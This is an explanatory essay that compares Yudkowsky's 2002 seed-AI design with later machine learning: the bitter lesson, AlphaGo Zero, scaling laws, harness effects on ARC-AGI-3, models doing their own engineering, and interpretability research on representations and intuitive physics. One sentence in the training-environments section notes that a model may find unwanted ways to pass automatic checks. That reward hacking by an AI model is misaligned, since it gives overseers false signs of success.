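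1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

for r below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the series has no limit. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of this kind, and wrote that nobody knew where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast it would go. He did argue that an AI was unlikely to stay near human ability for long, since it would be a strange coincidence if the limits on intelligence lay exactly there. But r need not stay constant. If an AI finds the easy improvements first, r will fall, and the process could stop at any level, including one well below the human.

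## The opposing view: general learning methods instead of designed parts

DGI needs programmers to write its modalities and sequiturs and to build the worlds it learns in. Many AI researchers came to think that most of this work is unnecessary, because a general learning method with enough computing power will find the structure it needs on its own. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually outperform the others.

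### Sutton's argument

His evidence was the history of four fields. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a 1970s speech recognition competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much more computation. Computer vision began with programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Go (covered below) repeated the history of chess 20 years later.

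Each time, Sutton saw that building in human knowledge helped at first and that researchers enjoyed doing it. Progress then leveled off, and a breakthrough eventually came from search or learning on a larger scale.

Yudkowsky would have accepted part of this. He also told programmers not to write down what they know, and Sutton's wish for machines that "can discover like we can" would fit in the 2002 paper. They disagree about the layer beneath that knowledge. Yudkowsky's billiard-ball modality would have built in space and objects. Sutton wrote that designers should not build in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, because the world is endlessly complicated and the machine should find its own approximations.

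They also drew opposite lessons from the same chess match. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov's ability to compete with the machine using so little search showed what intelligence is, while Sutton thought the important fact was that the machine won.

The history is more mixed than the essay suggests. Deep Blue scored positions with a formula that its makers had tuned with the help of grandmasters, and Sutton says that learning played little part in its victory. He also chose his four examples after their outcomes were known. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a wider survey of 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference that found "strong adherence" to the principle. But published papers are better evidence of what researchers came to believe than of whether the alternatives would have failed.

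### Go without human knowledge

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still contained a good deal of Go knowledge. Its networks first learned from the games of strong human players. Their input also included features chosen by the programmers, such as how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group of stones had and whether a move would capture stones in a ladder, a long chase across the board.

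AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, took only the positions of the stones over the last few moves and whose turn it was as input. It learned entirely by playing itself, in a cycle of four steps.

1. The network looks at a position and gives a probability to each move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses these guesses to decide which continuations to explore, and comes back with better probabilities. For example, the network might give a move 0.2, and the search might raise this to 0.6.
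3. The program plays the game to the end this way and records who won.
4. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimates towards the actual result. The next search therefore starts from better guesses.

Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman after three days and stronger than every earlier version. He emphasises that it improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge.

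AlphaGo Zero directly tested one part of the 2002 plan, which had proposed a hand-written modality for Go. The programmers did not need one, at least to play the game well. (A later section discusses what such a network represents internally.) But people still designed parts of the system. They wrote its search procedure, gave it the exact rules and chose a type of network suited to a grid. Go also has a clear winner and can be simulated perfectly for as many games as needed, which is true of few real tasks.

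### Pictures as patches

Sutton noted in 2019 that vision networks still had convolution built in. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights at every place in a picture, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere else. The designers thus build in two assumptions about the world, that nearby points belong together and that an object stays the same when it moves sideways.

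The vision transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, dropped most of this. It cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch is 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because each pixel has a red, green and blue value. A learned matrix turns those numbers into a vector, and the network then treats the patches much like the words of a sentence. It also learns a vector for each position, and must learn from the training images which patches are neighbours.

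Vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on modest collections of images, but as well or better when trained on very large ones. Built-in structure can therefore make up for a lack of data, and its advantage shrinks as data become plentiful. Yudkowsky was planning for a young system with little experience, running on the computers of 2002, conditions in which built-in structure would have helped most.

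### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis goes further than Sutton did. It holds that the learning methods researchers already have will produce general intelligence if developers make the networks, the training data and the amount of computation large enough. Its main support is a regularity in the loss of language models. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that over a wide range the loss falls along a smooth curve as computation C grows, roughly of the form

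L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

where L₀ is the part that no amount of computation removes, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the computation, about a million times as much.

The improvement is slow, but developers can predict it before they pay for a larger training run, which no earlier theory of AI had let them do. But the curve doesn't show which abilities come with a given loss. An 11% drop in loss might bring a new skill or only better guesses about names and dates.

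By 2026 the hypothesis had partly held up. Developers got their best systems by adding reinforcement learning and ways to use more computation on a single answer, not just by scaling up next-token prediction. But nobody had to write a sensory modality or a concept system, and general language models were doing some tasks that used to require a specialised program. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, nearly reached the top score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a result discussed below.

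### Why gradient descent finds a path

Yudkowsky had good reasons to think that a blind search could not produce a mind, since changes that are useful only together are very hard to find. Ordinary code requires many such changes, because half of a working routine usually does nothing by itself.

A small example shows how training a network avoids this. Suppose a result depends on two parts, w₁ and w₂, that work only together, so that the output is w₁ × w₂, and the correct output is 1. If each part is either absent (0) or present (1), adding one of them leaves the output at 0, and the search learns nothing from it. Now let both be adjustable numbers that start at 0.1. The output is 0.01. With the loss

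(1 − w₁w₂)²

the slope for w₁ is −2(1 − w₁w₂)w₂, or about −0.2. This tells the training program to increase w₁, and the same holds for w₂. A step of a tenth of the slope takes each to about 0.12. As one part grows, it makes the other more useful, and after 20 such steps the output is about 0.98.

Each part helps a little as soon as the other is slightly present. This provides the series of small improvements that Yudkowsky had thought a search would need. If both numbers started at exactly 0, both slopes would be 0 and neither number would change, which is one reason engineers start a network with small random numbers.

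Redundancy also helps, because if 1,000 parameters each contribute a thousandth of a result, changing any one of them hardly matters. A large network has so many parameters that when some can't be improved, others usually can.

The same arithmetic gives pattern completion, which Yudkowsky had listed among the things neurons do easily and computers do not. A unit in a feed-forward block might add up ten clues that a text is about a light bulb, such as glass, a socket and a filament. Each clue counts 1, and the unit outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 5. If the text supplies seven clues, the unit outputs 2, and the network can continue as if the other three were there. An "if" statement that required all ten would fail. Attention is similarly tolerant, because a query that only partly matches a key still gets some of the value.

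The code level's counterpart in a transformer is therefore a short program and its learned weights. People write the program, but nearly everything specific to the world is in the weights. The weights are closer than the program is to neurons, which Yudkowsky named as the human equivalent of this level, because they are set by experience rather than written by people. If the four higher levels exist in a transformer, they are in what the weights compute.

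### Architecture or content

Robin Hanson, an economist, argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether one AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond everyone else's, which they called "foom". MIRI later published the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed partly about architecture, the basic design of a mind, and content, the things it knows and can do. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the debate, quotes Hanson as saying that growth is "largely about content". He said a mind needs "lots of good, powerful stuff in it". He accepted that there are insights about architecture but did not think they add up to enough.

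Hanson also compared minds to cities, describing them as vast structures whose parts depend intricately on each other. This description could fit the supersystem in the 2002 paper, but Hanson used it to argue against Yudkowsky that nobody knows enough to redesign such a structure all at once.

In 2017, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side because a simple design had beaten accumulated knowledge, and DeepMind had not needed to assemble components from a whole industry. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because events had favoured his side more than he had expected. He also wrote that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and lacked something that makes humans general. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, summarises Hanson's view as holding that intelligence rests on many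 tools, each only partly general, in which case one more powerful tool does little to settle the debate.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, thought the record favoured Hanson. Yudkowsky had pictured a small team with a few deep insights and a "brain in a box in a basement", while actual progress has taken enormous amounts of data and computation. Garfinkel granted that Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either. The record can also be read in Yudkowsky's favour, since one simple architecture has taken over field after field and developers mostly train new models from scratch instead of buying parts from one another, which is not what Hanson's picture suggests.

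Much of this dispute comes from how the terms are used. The Issawiki page raises the question of whether a simple learning algorithm that needs a great deal of experience counts as architecture or as content, and suggests separating the top-level program from what the program discovers. With that separation, each man is partly right. The program is short, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, and what it learns is vast and messy, as Hanson expected of any mind. Neither finding supports the 2002 plan, in which programmers would have written much of that content themselves.

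### What Yudkowsky later said about his design

Yudkowsky dropped the paper's theory before neural networks rose to prominence. Garfinkel quotes a recruitment page, from 2005 or earlier, on which Yudkowsky told would-be programmers that his institute planned to use "LOGI's successor", a theory he called considerably deeper. LOGI was his abbreviation for the paper's title.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky gave a reason for his dissatisfaction: he had thought in 2002 that he was writing about AI, but he was "still looking to the human brain for inspiration". Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, had asked whether the design was too close to the human one. Yudkowsky answered that people could probably not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while building it. He later dismissed this as an excuse. He wrote that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers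 only if they don't understand flight, and that those who truly understand it can build many kinds of flying machine.

Engineers can train a working network without knowing how it reaches its answers, so the assumption behind both the excuse and the correction, that builders must understand what they build, no longer holds.

In a September 2021 online discussion, whose transcript MIRI published, he expressed surprise at "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems" and called this very unpleasant to learn. He had once thought that recursive self-improvement was necessary to reach human level, a central part of the case for seed AI, but he could now imagine a system reaching or passing that level through computing power alone.

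He was more doubtful about language models. In the same discussion he said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "doesn't scale", and that he expected a general AI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games and plans ahead. People already knew that larger language models predicted text better, so he seems to have meant that GPT-3, once trained, had no good way to use extra computing power to improve its answers. Reasoning models can now do this, so his remark described GPT-3 fairly but was a poor guide to its successors.

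### Where the design went

The best reply to the bitter lesson is that people still design a great deal, but they design different parts of the system. They chose to use attention and to have each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. Adding to the input makes deep networks much easier to train, because it gives gradients a direct route back to the early layers. So the smoothness that gradient descent depends on is partly engineered.

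The tokenizer is designed too. It turns "bulb" into a single number, so the network has to learn from other text that the word has four letters. Developers also choose the training data. If computer code makes up 5% of the available text and they raise its share of the training data to 20%, code appears four times as often in training.

Training environments are the closest match to anything in the 2002 paper, since they work on much the same principle as Yudkowsky's microtasks. Reasoning Gym, an open collection of small programs from 2025, generates puzzles in subjects such as algebra, logic and graph theory, adjusts their difficulty and checks the answers automatically. A developer can use the checks as the score in reinforcement learning. A modern model may find some unwanted way to pass these checks, just as Yudkowsky's AI might have timed its own processing instead of counting.

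Designers of training environments have adopted Yudkowsky's teaching method, but they apply it to systems that have already learned much more. A microtask was meant to teach "five" to a system with almost no concepts, so the programmers had to plan every step towards it. A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written before it gets its first puzzle, and the puzzles mostly train it to use what it has learned.

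### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model sees, what it can do and what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, showed how much the harness can matter. A player has to work out each game's rules and goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on the benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept a record of moves and short notes, but dropped the oldest part once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced old material. The score on the public games rose from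 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* followed in September from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The foundation tested Astra on unpublished games, using two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its own models. Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

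| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both are set to "max" and 45 when both are set to "high". The technology site TNW pointed out that Astra at no effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

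Since the weights were the same throughout, the gap shows that software outside the network can determine whether a system can carry what it has learned from one move to the next. In Yudkowsky's theory, a train of thought depends on imagery that persists between thoughts. A harness that deletes the reasoning after each move removes much of what would serve as that imagery.

The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and works mainly by giving the model's own earlier reasoning back to it, so the gap doesn't show that the adapter supplied the intelligence. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the unpublished games and Astra 62.7%, which also shows a large improvement in the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so the Standard harness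 tests them in a condition they were not trained for and doesn't measure the "bare" model. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage even in that condition.

This partly supports Sutton's view, because the design that helped was a general kind of memory with no theory of games in it. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built. How far that result supports either side depends on whether the harness contains anything specific to the games.

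At "max" in the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. This weakens an old complaint about general learning methods, that they need far more experience than people do, although the count leaves out Astra's training. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was a general AI, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

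### Models that do the design work

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. For each game it made its own tools, including programs to read the board, model the game and plan moves. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. A program that reads the board does a small part of the job that Yudkowsky gave to the programmers of a modality, but here the model wrote the program when it needed it.

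AI companies now also use models for their own engineering. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its own models produced the ratings behind the second. The share of code is also weak evidence of who decided what to build.

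If the figures are roughly right, design work is moving from people to models, as Yudkowsky wanted. But his seed AI would have rewritten its own routines, one at a time, and run on the improved version. Claude mostly helps write software and run experiments for a later model, whose weights come from another round of training.

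## What would count as a counterpart in a trained network

Nobody builds the five levels into a transformer, but training might produce something like them. Researchers who look inside trained networks often describe what they find in terms close to Yudkowsky's, such as "features" and "concepts". There are at least three views of these findings. On the rediscovery view, the structure of the world favours certain kinds of organisation, so any capable learner develops them. On the labelling view, the resemblance is mostly verbal, because observers read human categories into patterns that work in some other way. On the entanglement view, networks solve many of the problems that people solve, but their organisation has no separable levels.

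### The case for rediscovery

Different networks often learn similar things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied individual features in vision networks, proposed that similar features and connections form across networks. They called this universality and presented it as speculative. Many vision networks learn filters for edges at particular angles, which animal brains also have. Researchers can also join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion, and the combined network still works well.

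In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further and argued that networks trained on different data, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to the pictures and text.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared networks by checking whether they treat the same items as similar. It gave a vision network a set of pictures and a language model the captions, then listed each item's nearest neighbours in each network and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also had more overlap with one another.

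They suggested three causes: fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also showed mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs. The dot product of its vectors for a and b then approaches, up to a constant,

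log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

For example, if lemons appear in 1% of scenes and yellow objects in 2%, they would appear together by chance in 0.02%. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, ten times as often, the value is log 10, or about 2.3. A network trained on text gets the same value if sentences mention the two together as often as pictures show them together.

The proof requires every picture and every sentence to correspond to exactly one event. Real captions don't meet this requirement, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. But evidence from colour gives the idea some support. A map of colours roughly like the one people perceive emerged both from statistics on which colours occur together in pictures and from language models trained only on text.

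The agreement between language and vision networks is far from complete, with a best score of 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per list and about 1,000 items, an item's two lists share 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this agreement is strong or weak. They also acknowledged that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could cause convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

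### Correcting the similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Many similarity scores rise when the vectors have more dimensions, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that means 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

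Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeats the whole comparison many times. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. For a raw score s with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Suppose two small networks have a similarity score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and two large networks score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the large networks no longer look more alike than the small ones.

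After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement of items mostly lost their trend. With linear CKA, a widely used measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items. They regard this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

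*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks are converging towards. For the 2002 theory, that lack of consensus matters more than the exact scores, because two networks can both represent lemons as close to limes without either having a concept level or any of the theory's other four levels. Convergence makes the rediscovery view more plausible, but it doesn't show that networks are converging on Yudkowsky's design.

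### The case that the resemblance is verbal

A researcher who finds a direction that responds to text about glass will probably call it "glass". Yudkowsky's random-label test applies here too, because renaming the direction G0025 changes nothing in the network. If the direction also responds to ice, it is unclear whether it stands for glass, for transparent solids, or for "glass or ice". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis, and warns that without a better account of what fixes a representation's content, researchers may mistake accidental correlations for representations.

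Networks can also be similar for reasons unrelated to learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found that the untrained models were more alike, with a similarity of 0.864 against 0.612 for the trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design and the inputs. Among trained models, similarity was concentrated in the processing of input, before the answer was determined, and was strongest on hard problems where reasoning failed.

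These figures use CKA, the measure that lost much of its trend after correction, so they don't rule out growing agreement about nearest neighbours. But they suggest the answer may differ between levels. Networks could converge on something like perception and still reason in different ways.

The labelling view is strongest when the evidence is only correlational. It is harder to defend when researchers change a pattern and the network then behaves as the pattern's name suggests it should.

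### The case for entanglement

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture to see how the network builds the image.

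The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose some, and the site then made mutated versions of the networks that had produced them. Nobody set out to make a skull. For the second, the researchers trained a network with the same arrangement of layers, starting from random weights, to copy the picture by gradient descent, and the copy looked identical.

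The networks were very different inside. The bred network represented the skull's symmetry early and used separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network did not represent the symmetry until its final layer, and changing any of its weights distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The researchers called this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits what should be one piece of knowledge into disconnected parts, and entangled because those parts interfere with things that should be independent.

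Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. When they asked GPT-3 to add up pencils, pens and erasers, it was right all three times, but with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese it was wrong all three times. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They reply that a model can behave perfectly and still be fractured inside, as the skull example shows. That is true, but it means that failures support their hypothesis while successes don't count against it, so settling the matter would require looking inside the network.

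Their explanation resembles Yudkowsky's case for teaching "five" in small steps. Picbreeder's visitors had found symmetric shapes long before anyone found a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry. A language model, by contrast, is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and might learn a separate, rough kind of arithmetic for calculus.

The skull is still a toy example, because a network trained on one picture has little reason to learn a general rule about skulls. The researchers acknowledge that many more examples might lead a network to unify its knowledge. The bred network also shows that entanglement isn't inevitable in neural networks, and it may depend on how they learn.

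### What is computed, how, and in what hardware

The two skulls illustrate a distinction drawn by David Marr, a neuroscientist whose work on vision the 2002 paper cites. Marr thought a full account of any system that processes information must answer three questions.

1. What does the system compute, and why is that the right thing to compute?
2. What procedure does it use, and how does it represent its input and output?
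3. How does the hardware carry out the procedure?

Marr called these levels of analysis. They are three descriptions of the same system, whereas Yudkowsky's levels are different parts of a mind.

Two systems can match on one question and differ on the others. A table of sums and a binary adder can give the same answers on the same computer by different procedures. A person with a pencil can follow the adder's procedure on different hardware. Two transformers with the same design can run on identical chips while one translates French and the other plays chess. The same procedure can also serve different purposes, such as adding up prices or distances. The two skull networks compute the same picture with the same arrangement of layers but build it in different ways.

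The claim that a mind has five levels is mainly about how the mind works, so a language model's good answers cannot confirm it. But for many of the parts, Yudkowsky left the mechanism open. For example, a concept has to recognise and alter imagery, and storing the centre and spread of a cluster was only one way he suggested to do this. A network's counterpart must therefore do the same job within the whole system, but it may use a different method and different hardware.

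### Three tests

The weakest test for a counterpart is whether researchers can read the relevant information out of the network, usually with a probe. A harder test is whether the network uses that information, which researchers check by changing it and observing the effect. The hardest test is whether that information plays the role it has in the theory.

An invented example shows how a network can pass the first test and fail the second. A small language model reads about a falling object and predicts whether it will break. In the training texts, everything that lands on stone breaks and everything that lands on carpet survives. Two numbers in the activation vector matter here. The first, g, is 1 if the object is glass and 0 if it isn't. The second, s, is 1 for a stone floor and 0 for carpet. The network computes

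score for "broke" = 4s − 2

and turns the score into a probability with the function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A probe that looks at g identifies glass objects every time. But when a glass falls on stone, the score is 2 and the probability of "broke" is 0.88, and changing g from 1 to 0 affects neither. Changing s from 1 to 0 lowers the probability to 0.12. The network contains the information about glass but doesn't use it in this prediction. Real transformers could easily do the same, because their layers add to the vector and may leave information about a word in place long after it is useful.

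*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be indistinguishable by observation yet respond differently to an intervention. But interventions can mislead too. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studied a transformer in which certain units each compute a named combination of two properties. Switching off any one of these units made almost no difference, but switching off all of them raised the loss by 0.65, which roughly halves the probability that the network typically gives to the correct token. A researcher who tested only single units would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use them.

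The two possible explanations are that the network keeps many copies of each combination or that it spreads each one across many units. Further analysis suggested that the early layers keep copies and the later layers spread combinations across units. In the later layers, no single unit could reproduce the combinations that the network used, which is some evidence for the entanglement view in a transformer.

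The opposite mistake is to treat any drop in performance after removing a component as evidence that the model uses that component. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), removing one group of attention heads lowered a model's accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. Its representation of concepts, measured by how well it held up across two question formats, did not get worse. Removing comparable random groups lowered accuracy by 0 to 8.5 points, so the result is weak evidence that these particular heads help with the task without building the concepts.

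The role test requires more than an effect on the output. Suppose the network did use g, and setting g to 1 for a rubber ball made "broke" more likely. Then g would pass the second test. But for g to work as the concept "glass" in Yudkowsky's sense, the network would also have to treat the ball as glass in other ways, such as by describing it as transparent or its pieces as sharp. The network would still have to treat it as a ball, just as the imagined red lemon has to remain a lemon.

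### Where the views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on five points.

| Disputed point | Rediscovery | Labelling | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must people design perception? | Training produces general features in stages | Probes find features that the network doesn't use | The network relies on many narrow rules |
| Do detectors also control? | The same direction reports a feature and produces it | Adding the direction has no coherent effect | Adding it also changes unrelated things |
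| Do concepts have separable parts? | One part can change while the rest stay the same | The parts exist only in the researcher's description | One concept exists in several disconnected versions |
| Is there a workspace for combining concepts? | Activations record which concept applies to which object | Activations record little more than which words occurred | Familiar combinations have machinery of their own |
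| Does written reasoning do the work? | Changing a step changes the answer to match | The answer doesn't depend on the text | The answer depends on the text in some tasks and on shortcuts in others |

A network could fit one view on perception and another on deliberation. The tests also apply differently to deliberation, because a chain of thought is already written in words anyone can read. Passing the first test, whether the content can be read out, is therefore almost no evidence of a counterpart, and researchers have to change the text to find out whether the answer depends on it.

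## Whether perception has to be designed: physics, board games, code and text

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write early modalities for billiard balls, a Go board and program code. Researchers have since trained networks in domains closely related to all three without writing a modality for any of them. These networks have to learn what stays the same when the input changes. Text alone is a harder case, because a network trained only on text gets no sensory input.

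### Objects in video

V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip from the rest. An encoder turns the visible part into vectors, and a predictor uses them to estimate the hidden part's vectors rather than its pixels. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between these estimates and the actual vectors. The encoder can therefore drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. Prediction would be trivially easy if the encoder dropped everything, so the actual vectors come from a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

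Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method from infant psychology. They showed it pairs of clips that differed in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one clip but never reappears in the other. They used prediction error as the measure of surprise, and the network passed if its error was higher for the impossible clip. It was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. Untrained networks scored close to chance, and a network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did only slightly better. Even a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% on IntPhys.

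They concluded that knowledge of objects need not be built in, which is nearly the opposite of the plan for the billiard-ball modality. But they gave each network the amount of preceding video that suited it best, so these are best-case figures. V-JEPA also did no better than untrained networks on collisions and solidity, which are central to a billiard-ball world.

Models did worse on harder tests. Most scored at chance on *IntPhys 2* (2025), which uses more realistic scenes. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 54% for the 128-hour network from the earlier study, 52% for a successor trained on over 1.7 million hours, and 96% for people.

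An experiment suggests why the surprise score can mislead. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening.

| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | possible | impossible |
| Ball falls further | impossible | possible |

V-JEPA 2, the successor network, had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. It therefore seemed to detect the impossible event when the ball stopped above the opening, but it gave the wrong result with the platform, where the ball should stop. With a fixed surprise threshold, it flagged every clip in which a ball landed on the platform and stayed there.

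The error can also be in the wrong place. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each violation became visible in 150 pairs of clips. A partly trained V-JEPA judged 66 pairs correctly by its error over the whole picture. In 19 of these, judging by the error at the violation alone would have given the wrong answer.

A network may still contain information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes to tell possible from impossible clips, and with V-JEPA 2 the probes were right 58% of the time. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys 2 rose from 41% with a linear probe to 78% with a more flexible one that could compare moments in time, though such a probe may compute part of the distinction itself. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found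 that the distinction becomes readable about a third of the way through the layers and is clearest near the middle, so the network does seem to build it up in stages.

The best sign of a modality in these networks is how they handle changes in appearance. When Hristov and colleagues shifted the colours of a clip, its first-layer vectors moved by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated clips, and its last-layer vectors by only 8%. A probe could still identify changes in appearance with about 98% accuracy. The network had thus learned to treat colour much as sight treats the angle of a chess pawn, although nobody had designed it to do so.

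### Planets and the format of the input

Billiard balls have a close relative in planets, which obey the same laws of motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

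F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. A network that already kept track of masses and distances should pick this up easily. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a different formula in each sample of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

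Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the input format. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a token with its own random starting vector. Neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as G0025 and G0026, and even 20 billion tokens of training produced only a rough map of space. Liu's team gave a transformer the coordinates as numbers, and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. It then predicted orbits well, but by fitting ellipses to them, as Kepler had done. Forces could be read precisely from the network only when its context was limited to the last two positions.

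The arithmetic of motion shows why two positions make the difference. For a short time step Δt and an acceleration a,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles its sun at distance 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimals. A network given only two positions has to work out that 0.04, which amounts to computing the force, as in Newton's method. A network given 100 positions can instead extend the ellipse, as in Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues found that this made its predictions more accurate, so training for accuracy alone favoured Kepler's method.

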